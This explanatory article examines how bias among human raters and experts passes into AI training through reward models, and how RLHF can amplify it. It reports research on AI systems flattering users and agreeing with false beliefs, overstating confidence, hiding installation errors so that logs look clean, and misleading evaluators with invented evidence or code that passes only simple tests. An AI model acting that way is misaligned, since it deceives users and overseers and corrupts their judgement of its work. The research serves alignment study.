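# Detecting expert bias before human judgement is used to train AI systems

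## Human judgement as training data and how it goes wrong

Developers of AI systems rely on human judgement at several points in training. A language model, the kind of system behind today's chat assistants, first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. This makes it fluent but not reliably correct or helpful, so people write example answers, mark material as right or wrong, and choose between answers the system has produced. Training then adjusts the system until its behaviour fits those judgements. For subjects such as medicine or law, developers turn to experts, people whose judgement they use because of their skill in the subject. A rater is anyone, expert or not, who scores or compares a system's outputs.

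Some of the mistakes experts make are biased in the same direction. If most specialists in a field state weak conclusions too firmly, a system that learns from them will tend to do the same, and training can amplify the fault. Detecting expert bias means finding these shared tendencies, preferably before the system learns from the judgements.

### Demonstrations, labels and preference pairs

Expert judgement enters training in three forms. In a demonstration, an expert does the task and the system learns to imitate the result. For example, a physician might write an exemplary reply to a patient's question. A label is an expert's answer about an existing item, such as "diseased" or "healthy" for a photograph of a retina. A preference pair is two outputs for the same prompt, with a record of which one a rater preferred.

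Overconfidence enters each kind of training data differently. A physician may write "this is a viral infection" when the evidence only makes that probable. A two-way label cannot record doubt, so a near-guess and a certain judgement produce identical records. In a preference pair, a rater who likes firm answers picks the firm one, and the record doesn't show why.

In lecture slides, Obermeyer (2023), a researcher on machine learning and health policy, lists retinal images, electrocardiograms and digital pathology as areas of medicine where machine learning adopted the practice of training on human labels "wholesale". He argues that algorithms trained on such labels learn to automate human judgement, and that they will copy the health system's problems and even scale them up. When specialists supply both the training labels and the test labels, "accuracy" means agreement with specialists,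 so testing does not reveal errors they all share.

The position paper *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) argues that developers who fit an AI system to observed human behaviour before deploying it build the biases in that behaviour into the model.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Preference pairs matter most in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its rationale is that people cannot write down exact rules for what they want but can often judge particular cases. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe the general scheme: ask people many questions about what they want, train a model of their answers, and optimise the AI system to do well according to that model. For a language model, the steps are usually as follows.

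1. Developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on demonstrations, so that its answers are at least passable.
2. They give it a prompt, collect two or more outputs, and ask a rater which is better. They do this for many thousands of prompts.
3. They train a second model, the reward model, on the resulting pairs. It takes a prompt and an output and returns a number, the reward, which predicts how highly raters would score that output.
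4. They train the first model to produce outputs with high reward. A penalty usually holds it close to its starting point. The optimisation strength, η, is how hard this step pushes towards high reward.
5. As the outputs change, developers may collect new comparisons and repeat the process, because a reward model is only accurate for the sort of output it has data about.

Raters see very few of the outputs the system produces in step 4. The reward model scores outputs in the raters' place, so any mistakes it learned from them affect all of the training in that step.

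Step 3 needs an assumption about how preferences relate to quality, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It makes the chance of preferring output A to output B a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[r(A) − r(B)]))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two outputs, and β, the rationality parameter, is how reliably a person's choices follow the reward. With β at zero, the rater chooses at random. With β at 1 and a reward difference of 1, the rater picks the better output 73% of the time, and with a difference of 3, about 95% of the time. As β grows, the error rate falls toward zero. Developers fit the reward model by searching for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

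This is a fairly generous picture of human error. People go wrong, according to the formula, mainly when two outputs are close in quality. A single β also treats a rater as equally reliable on every topic, so that a cardiologist gets the same credit on tax law as on heart valves. (Comparisons alone cannot even fix β's size: double every reward, halve β, and the probabilities stay the same. In practice developers often just set it to 1.)

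The formula's most important assumption for bias is that the better output wins more than half of the time for any positive β. Suppose raters share a weakness for confident prose and choose the sounder of two answers only 45% of the time. The formula cannot represent this as a mistake by the raters. A 45% share fits only a negative reward difference, about −0.2 when β is 1, so a reward model fitted correctly to these choices scores the worse answer higher.

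### Why more data cures noise but not bias

Noise is random error. One rater is tired, another misreads a line, and over many judgements these mistakes cancel out. Bias is error in the same direction across cases or people, so averaging does not remove it.

For numerical ratings the difference takes one line of algebra. Let each rating equal the true value plus a shared bias b plus an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of the average of n ratings is then

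b² + σ²/n

Collecting more ratings shrinks only the second term. On a 100-point scale, with b at 5 and σ at 20, a single rating is typically off by about 20.6 points, an average of 100 ratings by 5.4, and an average of 10,000 by 5.0. After the first hundred or so, the developer is paying for ratings that barely reduce the error.

Majority voting can amplify a shared bias. If 101 raters answer a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, which is the familiar case for the wisdom of crowds. If a shared bias lowers each rater's chance to 45%, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, far less often than any single rater.

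| Raters | Majority right, if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

A real dataset would mix the two kinds of question. If raters have a 60% chance of being right on four questions in five and a 45% chance on the fifth, a single rater is right 57% of the time and a panel of 101 about 81% of the time. That looks like a success, and the developer would probably report it as one. But a larger panel only moves the figure towards 80%, because it is wrong almost every time on the remaining fifth of the questions. Individual raters would still be divided on those questions, but successive panels would nearly always choose the same wrong answer, and developers often take such agreement as a sign of quality.

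Whether an error counts as bias depends partly on the pool of experts. In a panel of twenty surgeons from different hospitals, one surgeon's odd habit is noise because the other nineteen do not share it, while a habit that all twenty learned from the same textbook is bias. Hiring people with different training therefore helps, except with errors that the whole profession shares.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that when AI agents do safety research, their outputs will contain errors that nobody detects, because human judgement is systematically flawed on tasks without clear criteria. Existing methods for supervising this work may not help because, according to the paper, they lack a good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, ten reports that share a flaw provide little more evidence than one.

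### Overconfidence and its neighbours

Overconfidence deserves particular attention in training data, because an expert's stated confidence is often the only clue to which judgements a developer should trust. The word covers several things. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), separate three:

- Overestimation is thinking that one has done better than one has. A student who believes she answered five of ten questions correctly, and answered three, has overestimated her score.
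- Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others, as when a student guesses that she came top and half of the class beat her.
- Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, and for many such ranges, fewer than half contain the true figure.

Moore and Healy's experiment shows that these are not one trait, although researchers have often treated them as one. They gave 82 participants, recruited at Carnegie Mellon University, 18 ten-question trivia quizzes that were easy, medium or hard. On the hard quizzes, people overestimated their scores, averaging 0.71 but thinking they had scored 1.50. On the easy quizzes, they slightly underestimated, averaging 8.86 but thinking they had scored 8.64. Placement showed the opposite pattern, as people tend to believe that they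 are worse than others on hard tasks and better than others on easy ones.

Moore and Healy's explanation is that people have imperfect information about their own performance, so they shift their estimates towards what they expected beforehand. This does not require vanity. Suppose someone expected to score 5 out of 10, scored 1, and gives her expectation a weight of one fifth. Her estimate is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, which is too high. She knows even less about other people's performance, so she shifts her estimate of their scores further towards her expectation, perhaps to 3, and concludes that they did better than she did.

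Developers usually pay for experts because the questions are hard. If the quiz results carry over, these experts will overestimate their accuracy while rating themselves below their colleagues, and a developer will learn nothing useful about their accuracy from their modesty about rank. The results may not carry over, because the participants were mostly young people answering trivia. On Moore and Healy's theory, familiarity with a class of problems should also improve people's sense of how they did, so experts should judge their own performance better. The theory does not explain overprecision, which is the more persistent form of overconfidence. Its size depends on how the question is worded, but in the studies they review it does not become underprecision. A developer wants experts to be calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches the share of their answers that prove right.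 One simple measure, which *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* uses for medical judgements, is average confidence minus average accuracy.

Three other biases come up often. Anchoring is letting an irrelevant starting figure influence a later estimate. Confirmation bias is seeking and accepting evidence for what one already believes and discounting other evidence. Base-rate neglect is judging a case by its particular features while ignoring how common the condition is, as when a doctor treats a positive test for a very rare disease as near proof that the patient has it.

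Expertise does not reliably protect against bias. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the listed price influenced their valuations as strongly as it did those of undergraduates. The students admitted the influence, while the agents largely denied it and cited the property's features and their professional judgement. Asking experts whether they were biased is therefore a poor test for bias in the data they provide.

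There is less evidence on how strongly such effects operate when people rate AI outputs. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (2026), a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, states that anchoring and similar distortions contaminate the feedback used to train production systems, but also that researchers have rarely applied research on these biases to open-ended judgements of language. Valuing a house and choosing between two essays are different tasks, so a bias that is large in one may be small in the other.

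Irving and Askell note that people may also answer wrongly because they lack knowledge (a malpractice question may need both medicine and law) or cannot work a problem through in the time available. Either limitation can bias the data, even though neither is a bias in the psychologist's sense. For example, raters who cannot check a proof may all judge it by how tidy it looks.

### The warning from medicine

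The worry that training would reproduce expert error predates chat assistants. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) argue in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that neither the inputs nor the outcomes in health data are measured perfectly, so algorithms can reproduce and even magnify existing errors in human judgement.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer predicted stroke by fitting a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to patients' demographic details and their diagnoses from the previous year. The strongest predictors included a prior stroke and cardiovascular disease, as expected, but also accidental injury, a benign breast lump, colonoscopy and sinusitis.

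Sinusitis is probably linked to stroke in the records because people who see a doctor about it use health care, which makes a doctor more likely to find their strokes. The same is true of people who go for a colonoscopy. Sinusitis itself is not a plausible cause of stroke. A stroke is recorded only if the patient seeks care and a doctor suspects a stroke, orders tests and writes down the diagnosis. The model predicts recorded stroke, which therefore depends on patients' habits and doctors' decisions as well as illness. If a hospital used the model's scores to decide whom to examine, it would give more attention to people who already get plenty, and the patients whom doctors overlook would continue to look healthy in the data.

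Heart attack records have the same problem. Discover's *How bias can creep into health care algorithms and data* explains that an attack no doctor diagnoses never enters the patient's record, and AI systems learn from those records. "We almost never observe the thing that we really care about," Obermeyer told the magazine. Collecting more records from the same hospitals would not help, because the missing cases skew the data in one direction, as the algebra above shows.

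### The AI Security Institute's research agenda

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, now treats human error as a central problem in making AI systems behave as people want. In Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, the argument is that human judgements enter at every stage, from choosing data and learning preferences to auditing finished systems and overseeing them at work, and that researchers have barely examined the cognitive and social properties of those judgements. The paper names five bottlenecks in human supervision:

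1. biased and context-sensitive judgement;
2. plural and contested values;
3. limited attention and throughput;
4. limited counterfactual reasoning, that is, reasoning about what would have happened otherwise;
5. expertise-limited verification, where the rater does not know enough to check the work.

Contested values differ from the other four difficulties, which can all produce judgements that are wrong by the rater's own standards. Two raters who want different things can disagree without either being mistaken, and a developer who "corrects" one of them is taking a side.

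*Cognitive Science*, a page of AISI's research agenda, defines part of this problem under the heading "Systematic human error". It asks how to design evaluation to minimise the damage from raters' limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots. It assumes that outputs have a true quality that someone could in principle know, even if nobody can see it immediately, and that the model knows more about the task than its raters do. The second assumption does not fit every use of expert data, since developers often hire specialists precisely because the model knows less than they do, but it fits more uses as models improve.

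The agenda lists eight sub-problems. Some concern whether raters do better when they have more time, though they then produce fewer judgements, or when they can discuss a case first or question the model. Others concern how developers combine judgements. AISI asks whether pooling many raters would help, and the voting example partly answers this by showing that pooling helps against noise but not against a bias that the whole pool shares.

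It also asks whether developers should give more weight to judgements that raters make with more confidence. This works only if more confident judgements are more often correct. Suppose two raters are both right 60% of the time, but one says they are 60% sure and the other says 95%. A standard rule, which weights each vote by the logarithm of the stated odds, would give the overconfident rater about seven times as much influence. AISI's version suggests that developers could give less weight to poorly calibrated raters, but they would first have to identify them.

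The remaining proposals use other AI systems, either to assist the rater or to point out flaws in the model's argument. AISI asks whether people would ignore such help or follow it slavishly. Requarth describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting the difficult cancers when computer-aided detection was switched on.

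## How a rater's bias becomes a system's misbehaviour

A rater's bias affects users only after developers fit a reward model to the ratings and train the system against it. The bias could shrink during these two steps, but it can also grow. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when it grows. The paper is about sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's stated belief when it is false or unsound, but most of its algebra holds for any behaviour that is either present in an answer or absent, including overconfident wording.

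### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that he thinks it does. (It doesn't.) Some answers agree with him and some correct him. Call a comparison between one answer of each kind a mixed pair. According to Shapira and colleagues, only mixed pairs can raise the reward of one kind of answer relative to the other, so they define bias on those pairs alone. For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds:

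B = average of ln[P / (1 − P)]

If raters have no preference, B is zero. If they prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time in every mixed pair, B is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5.

The reward gap is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap equals B when raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the developer has unlimited comparisons. This is because, in that model with β at 1, the difference in reward between two answers equals the log-odds of the raters' choice between them, so the averages of these two quantities are also equal.

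Real choices never fit the formula perfectly, so the paper also bounds how far the reward gap can fall short of B. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted ones are off by two percentage points on average, the shortfall is at most 0.02/(0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.22. A bias of 0.5 would then guarantee a positive gap, but a bias of 0.1 would not. In one of the paper's constructed cases, where the choices fit the formula badly, B is about 0.32 and the gap is slightly negative.

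B also differs from a simple count of wins. If 85% of agreeing answers beat corrections 70% of the time, and the other 15% are so alarming that they win only once in a thousand comparisons, agreement wins about 60% of mixed pairs. Yet B is −0.32, because the answers that almost always lose have large negative log-odds. A developer who only counted wins would therefore get the direction wrong.

Raters who favour answers that agree with the user can pass on this bias even when the dataset covers both sides of a controversy. They may prefer the answer that says a policy works when the user believes it does, and the answer that says it fails when another user believes that. The dataset would look balanced by topic, but the reward model would still learn to give higher scores to answers that agree with the user.

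### From a reward gap to changed behaviour

In its idealised form, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(ηr), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. The optimisation strength η is here the inverse of the weight on the penalty that holds the system near its starting point. (The paper writes β for it.) Shapira and colleagues derive from this an exact expression for the change in how often a behaviour occurs:

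change = Cov(g, e^(ηr)) / Z

g is 1 when an answer shows the behaviour and 0 when it doesn't, and Z is the average of e^(ηr). Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Both Cov and Z use the answers the system gave before this training. So the behaviour becomes more common exactly when answers that show it tend to get larger multipliers. When η is small, the sign of the average reward gap determines whether this happens.

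If reward is constant within each group, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(η × gap). With the gap of 0.5 from above and η = 2, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7, so a system that agreed with the false belief 30% of the time before training (odds of 3 to 7) agrees 54% of the time afterwards. At η = 6, the factor is about 20 and the system agrees 90% of the time.

| What raters prefer in mixed pairs | Agreement before training | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 4 | η = 6 |
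|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing answer, 62% of the time | 30% | 41% | 54% | 76% | 90% |
| Agreeing answer, 62% of the time | 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 17% |
| Correcting answer, 62% of the time | 30% | 21% | 14% | 5.5% | 2.1% |

In the top row, raters chose agreement in 62% of mixed pairs, and the resulting system agrees 90% of the time. In the middle row, the starting system almost never agreed with the false belief, and light training does little damage. Shapira and colleagues note that the amplification almost disappears when the starting system is confident in the correct answer regardless of the user's opinion. In the bottom row, the same process turns a modest preference for the truth into a strong tendency, which is why developers train on preferences at all.

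The average reward gap becomes a poor guide to the effect of training as η grows, because strong training favours the few best-rewarded answers in each group. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 1, while 95% of agreeing answers earn 0 and the remaining 5%, which are unusually charming, earn 3. Agreeing answers then earn 0.85 less on average than corrections. If 30% of answers agree before training, that share falls to 24% at η = 1 but rises to 55% at η = 2. A developer who had checked only average rewards, or tested only a lightly trained version, would have expected agreement to fall.

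Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N selection, the system writes N answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. A similar covariance result holds, but it depends on how the rewards rank rather than on their size. If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, even slightly, a system that writes agreeing answers 30% of the time will return one 76% of the time when N is 4 and 94% of the time when N is 8.

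### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models have such gaps. They took factual questions from SycophancyEval, a test set that draws on existing quiz collections. In some versions the user tentatively suggests an answer, and in others the user challenges the system's first answer and asks whether it is sure. They had a language model write 128 answers to each prompt, half under an instruction to support the user's stance and half under an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all fitted to human comparisons, then scored the answers.

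The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and similar for the smallest reward model (about 0.4 billion parameters) and the largest (7 billion). The correcting answers therefore had the higher average reward on most prompts, and further training on this reward should have made the system more truthful there.

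Shapira and colleagues tested that prediction with the best-of-N check. They sorted prompts by the sign of the gap and had a different language model answer them. As N rose, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative one. They also compared an openly available model before and after reinforcement learning and found it more sycophantic afterwards. This result fits the theory only loosely, because that model may have been trained with a reward whose gap they did not measure.

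The best-of-N result is good evidence that a gap found with one model's answers predicts another model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about raters, because the same reward model both measured the gap and picked the answers, and the tests began with finished reward models instead of the human choices used to train them. The claim that biased choices produce the gap therefore rests on the theorems.

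There is also a problem of style. The instruction to support the user probably produced warmer and more assertive answers, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap may reflect a taste for that manner. They did not control for length or sentiment. A few prompts also contain no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user asks for a favourite colour and suggests blue. The reward models are small by the standards of deployed systems, so 30 to 40% is a figure for the open models they tested. (The paper derives a penalty on agreement that would block the increase, but does not try it out in training.)

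### Overconfidence on the same route

The algebra also applies to overconfidence, where the behaviour is giving a doubtful answer without a hedge. Suppose raters choose the hedged answer in 45% of the pairs that contain one hedged and one unhedged answer, and the system initially hedges on 40% of the questions where it should. If reward is constant within each group, the share of hedged answers falls to 17% at η = 6, so a five-point bias among raters removes more than half of the hedges.

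Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this bias in four preference datasets used to train an open reward model. They counted hedges, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", and expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than ones expressing certainty. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and raters slightly preferred plain statements to them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the raters were averse to uncertainty but did not favour certainty.

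Raters' aversion to hedging is enough to make a system sound confident, because readers take plain statements as confident ones. In the same paper, 25 participants saw hard questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of an AI's reply, and decided whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain, about as often as when it was emphatic. When the opening was hedged, they looked up the answer about 90% of the time.

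The counts are confounded because writers who hedge may also know less. A rater who rejects "I'm not sure, maybe Lagos" may be objecting to the answer, Lagos, rather than the hedge. Showing a bias against hedging itself would require pairs of answers that differ only in the hedge.

Zhou and colleagues also scored such openings directly with the reward model. Plain ones averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula with β at 1, the gap between plain and hedged implies that raters would prefer the plain opening 99.7% of the time, a far stronger preference than any in the datasets. Part of the penalty may come from the test itself, since a bare "I think it's" is unlike the full answers the reward model learned from. Either way, the system learns from the reward model's bias, which can be much larger than the raters' own.

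As this would predict, models in the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families without RLHF used more hedges than expressions of certainty, and the RLHF versions did the reverse.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested the effect of confidence stated as a number by attaching random confidence scores to two copies of the same answer, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models they tested consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the answer. The copies were otherwise identical, so quality cannot explain the difference. Leng and colleagues add that preference datasets generally contain no such scores, so the reward models must have carried over the preference from something else in the data, perhaps from wording. The language models shifted in the same direction, giving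 a spread of confidence scores on a set of common-sense questions before RLHF and mostly high ones afterwards.

Their remedy is to retrain the reward model to reward high confidence in answers raters chose and low confidence in answers they rejected. With one 8-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, this cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy by 6.44 points, and accuracy rose by 2.73 points. But the method treats the chosen answer as the correct one. If experts share a mistaken belief and choose answers that express it, the retraining would teach the system to state that belief with high confidence.

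Those measurements describe models from 2023 and 2024. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models put uncertainty into words, still concludes that RLHF amplifies the biases that make wording overconfident. It cites evidence like Zhou and colleagues', but also a 2023 finding that RLHF improves the calibration of the confidence a model states as a number, while worsening the calibration of its internal probabilities. Leng and colleagues found that RLHF made the stated numbers less well calibrated. The difference may depend on the models, so the safest reading is that RLHF's effect on stated numbers varies, while the evidence on wording is more consistent.

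*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) explains that a single system's numerical confidence can also differ from the confidence its wording conveys. If a model reports 70% confidence on each of 50 questions and gets 35 right, it is perfectly calibrated by the usual measure. But if every answer reads "The answer is X", users who trust the wording will be wrong 30% of the time. DeVilling argues that RLHF makes such wording the norm because raters penalise admissions of ignorance. This argument is philosophical, so evidence that raters do this has to come from counts like Zhou's.

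The 2026 paper by Shapira and colleagues bears on overconfidence only indirectly, because it leaves open how much an answer's style affects its reward. If reward models favour assertive answers whatever their content, some of the apparent reward for agreeing with the user is a reward for confidence. Separating the two would require comparing answers that agree with the user to answers that correct them, with the wording matched.

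### When raters see only part of the work

An agent is a system that carries out long tasks by running commands and using tools. A rater can read a whole chat answer, but much of an agent's work happens out of the rater's sight. The rater has to guess at the rest, and may be more confident in that guess than the evidence justifies.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models this process mathematically. The rater sees a set of observations, forms a belief about what happened, and prefers the piece of work with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF leaves the belief out and treats the choice as a judgement of the work itself. With unlimited data, it therefore trains the system to do whatever looks best to the rater.

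Their main example is an agent that installs software and can redirect error messages so that nobody sees them. In an illustration with invented numbers, a successful installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error −5, and a failure with a hidden error −6, since a hidden error is harder to repair. Half of all attempts fail, and a rater who sees a clean log is 90% sure that the installation worked.

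| The agent's habit | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves errors visible | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Hides every error | 2.0 | 8.4 |

The rater values a clean log at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−6), or 8.4, and the agent that hides errors produces only clean logs. Training will favour that agent by a wide margin, although its work is slightly worse.

Lower confidence alone would not solve this. Suppose the rater becomes only 50% sure that a clean log means success, which is exactly right for the agent that hides its errors. A clean log is now worth 2 to her and a visible error −5, so she still prefers the clean log. She would prefer the visible error only if she thought a clean log meant success less than about 6% of the time. Her belief needs to depend on how the agent behaves, because a clean log is worth 10 from an agent that leaves errors visible and 2 from one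 that hides them. Lang and colleagues note that a rater who knew exactly how the system behaves, and reasoned perfectly, would give correct feedback, but they regard this case as unrealistic.

They define two ways training can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the system makes its work look better than it is, as the installer does. In overjustification, it gives up some real performance to make a good impression, such as by filling the log with needless detail to reassure the rater. They prove that when the same events always produce the same observations, a system that RLHF has trained to look best must show at least one of the two whenever it falls short of the true best. Neither requires the system to intend anything. The proof assumes that raters choose sensibly given their beliefs, so real raters may do worse.

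Developers could try to model the rater's belief and correct for it. Lang and colleagues show that if developers know the belief exactly, the feedback is sometimes enough to determine the true value of the work. In other realistic cases, the true value remains ambiguous however much feedback developers collect.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested a related problem on people who could see everything but lacked the time to check it. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five readers recruited online, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word-pieces that language models process). Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own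 tests.

After RLHF, people approved the models' work more often, by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the passages (one figure for each of two reward models) and by 14.3 points on the programs, but the work was barely more correct. With one of those reward models, readers' error rate on the passages rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance on a question with two options. Among answers that were wrong both before and after training, the share that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The equivalent rise for programs was 18.3 points.

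The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write less readable programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try. Training directly rewarded passing such tests. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they imitated the checks of their students, who wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average, by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests in the collection. The programming result therefore shows what happens when training targets a realistic imitation of raters' checks. The reward models for the passages were based on human judgements.

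Readers also became confident in their wrong verdicts, but the payment scheme makes that confidence hard to interpret. A student earned $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence, $1 for a wrong one at full confidence, and $2 for saying they were unsure. Someone who thought the chances were even would therefore make $5 on average by claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues designed the scheme to discourage answers of 50%, and they warn against treating the confidence figures as true probabilities. Anyone who collects confidence ratings from experts can create the same incentive by mistake, and will then be unable to tell an honest expert from an overconfident one.

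Both papers predate the current generation of agents, and Wen and colleagues used models with only 7 billion parameters. The same concern appears in newer work, such as the 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues on AI agents that do safety research. When tasks are longer, a rater with a fixed amount of time checks a smaller share of the work.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known public case of such a failure involves users' ratings. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

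OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its later, fuller account describes several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an added reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and outsiders don't have the data to check it.

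The reward-gap algebra shows how a small change could have had this effect. When developers add rewards together, their gaps add too. Suppose the main reward favours correction by 0.3 and the users' ratings favour agreement by 0.5. If the ratings make up 30% of the total, the combined gap is −0.06 and training slightly reduces sycophancy. At 45% it is +0.06, and the same training increases it. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its weights.)

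None of this shows that experts are biased towards flattery, because the raters were users judging replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that users' ratings produce more sycophantic rewards than other people's ratings would, because people who hold a false belief tend to prefer answers that repeat it. If they are right, hiring independent experts removes much of the problem, except where the whole profession makes the same mistake as the user.

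Before the launch, OpenAI consulted experts through "vibe checks", sessions in which experienced model designers talk to a new model and judge whether it behaves as the company intends. Their expertise was in model behaviour, not medicine or law. Some reported that the update "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, though people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while, and some designers were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

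OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version while others keep the old one, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI launched based on that result and later called this the wrong decision. In a blog post the day OpenAI's account appeared, Willison (2025) identified the choice to trust evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks as the biggest miss.

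The A/B test could hardly have caught the fault because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the system had been trained partly on what users liked. The expert testers were useful because they judged by a different standard, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave.

It is hard to tell from one case how much weight testers' unease deserves. The account does not record how often testers have had doubts about an update that turned out to be fine, and a developer that held back every update that worried a tester might release very little. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good, and to adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

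## Telling a mistaken belief from a different goal

Before testing for bias, a developer has to choose a standard to compare the expert's judgement with. The standard might be a known answer, a later outcome, the expert's own judgements on other occasions, colleagues' judgements, or what the expert would say on reflection.

An expert whose judgement departs from the standard may believe something false, or may want something the developer did not expect. In an interview for *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), the AI researcher Owain Evans gave the example of someone who promises to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party. This could be a bias, or the person could simply value living for the moment. Evans thought that telling the two apart is difficult or even impossible in general.

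### What each standard can reveal

Questions with known answers give the clearest evidence of a false belief. The answer may come from a record or from logic, as it does in the Linda problem, an example used in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026). People read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and say which is more probable: that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second option, which cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Even here, the tester has to assume that people answered the question as written. Someone who took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist has misread the option, not made an error of probability. Many questions that developers hire experts to judge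 have no known answer, and an expert's errors on settled questions may differ from her errors on open ones.

Later outcomes, such as whether a patient turned out to have the disease, make it possible to answer questions that nobody could answer at the time, but they are often known only for the patients a doctor chose to test.

A developer can check whether an expert's judgements are consistent without knowing the right answers. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When day 30 arrives, this person will want the $100 instead. The reversal does not show which choice was the mistake. According to *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), a theoretical paper on what people choose to learn before a decision, that depends on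 why the preference changed. If the cause was temptation, the original preference seems the right standard, but if it was illness or parenthood, the new one does. A consistent expert can also be wrong, for example by overestimating every risk fivefold.

Comparing an expert with colleagues reveals individual habits but misses errors that the whole profession shares. An expert who disagrees with the rest may also be the only one who is right. Colleagues can even disagree about what counts as an error. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) collects evidence that these judgements vary, including a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

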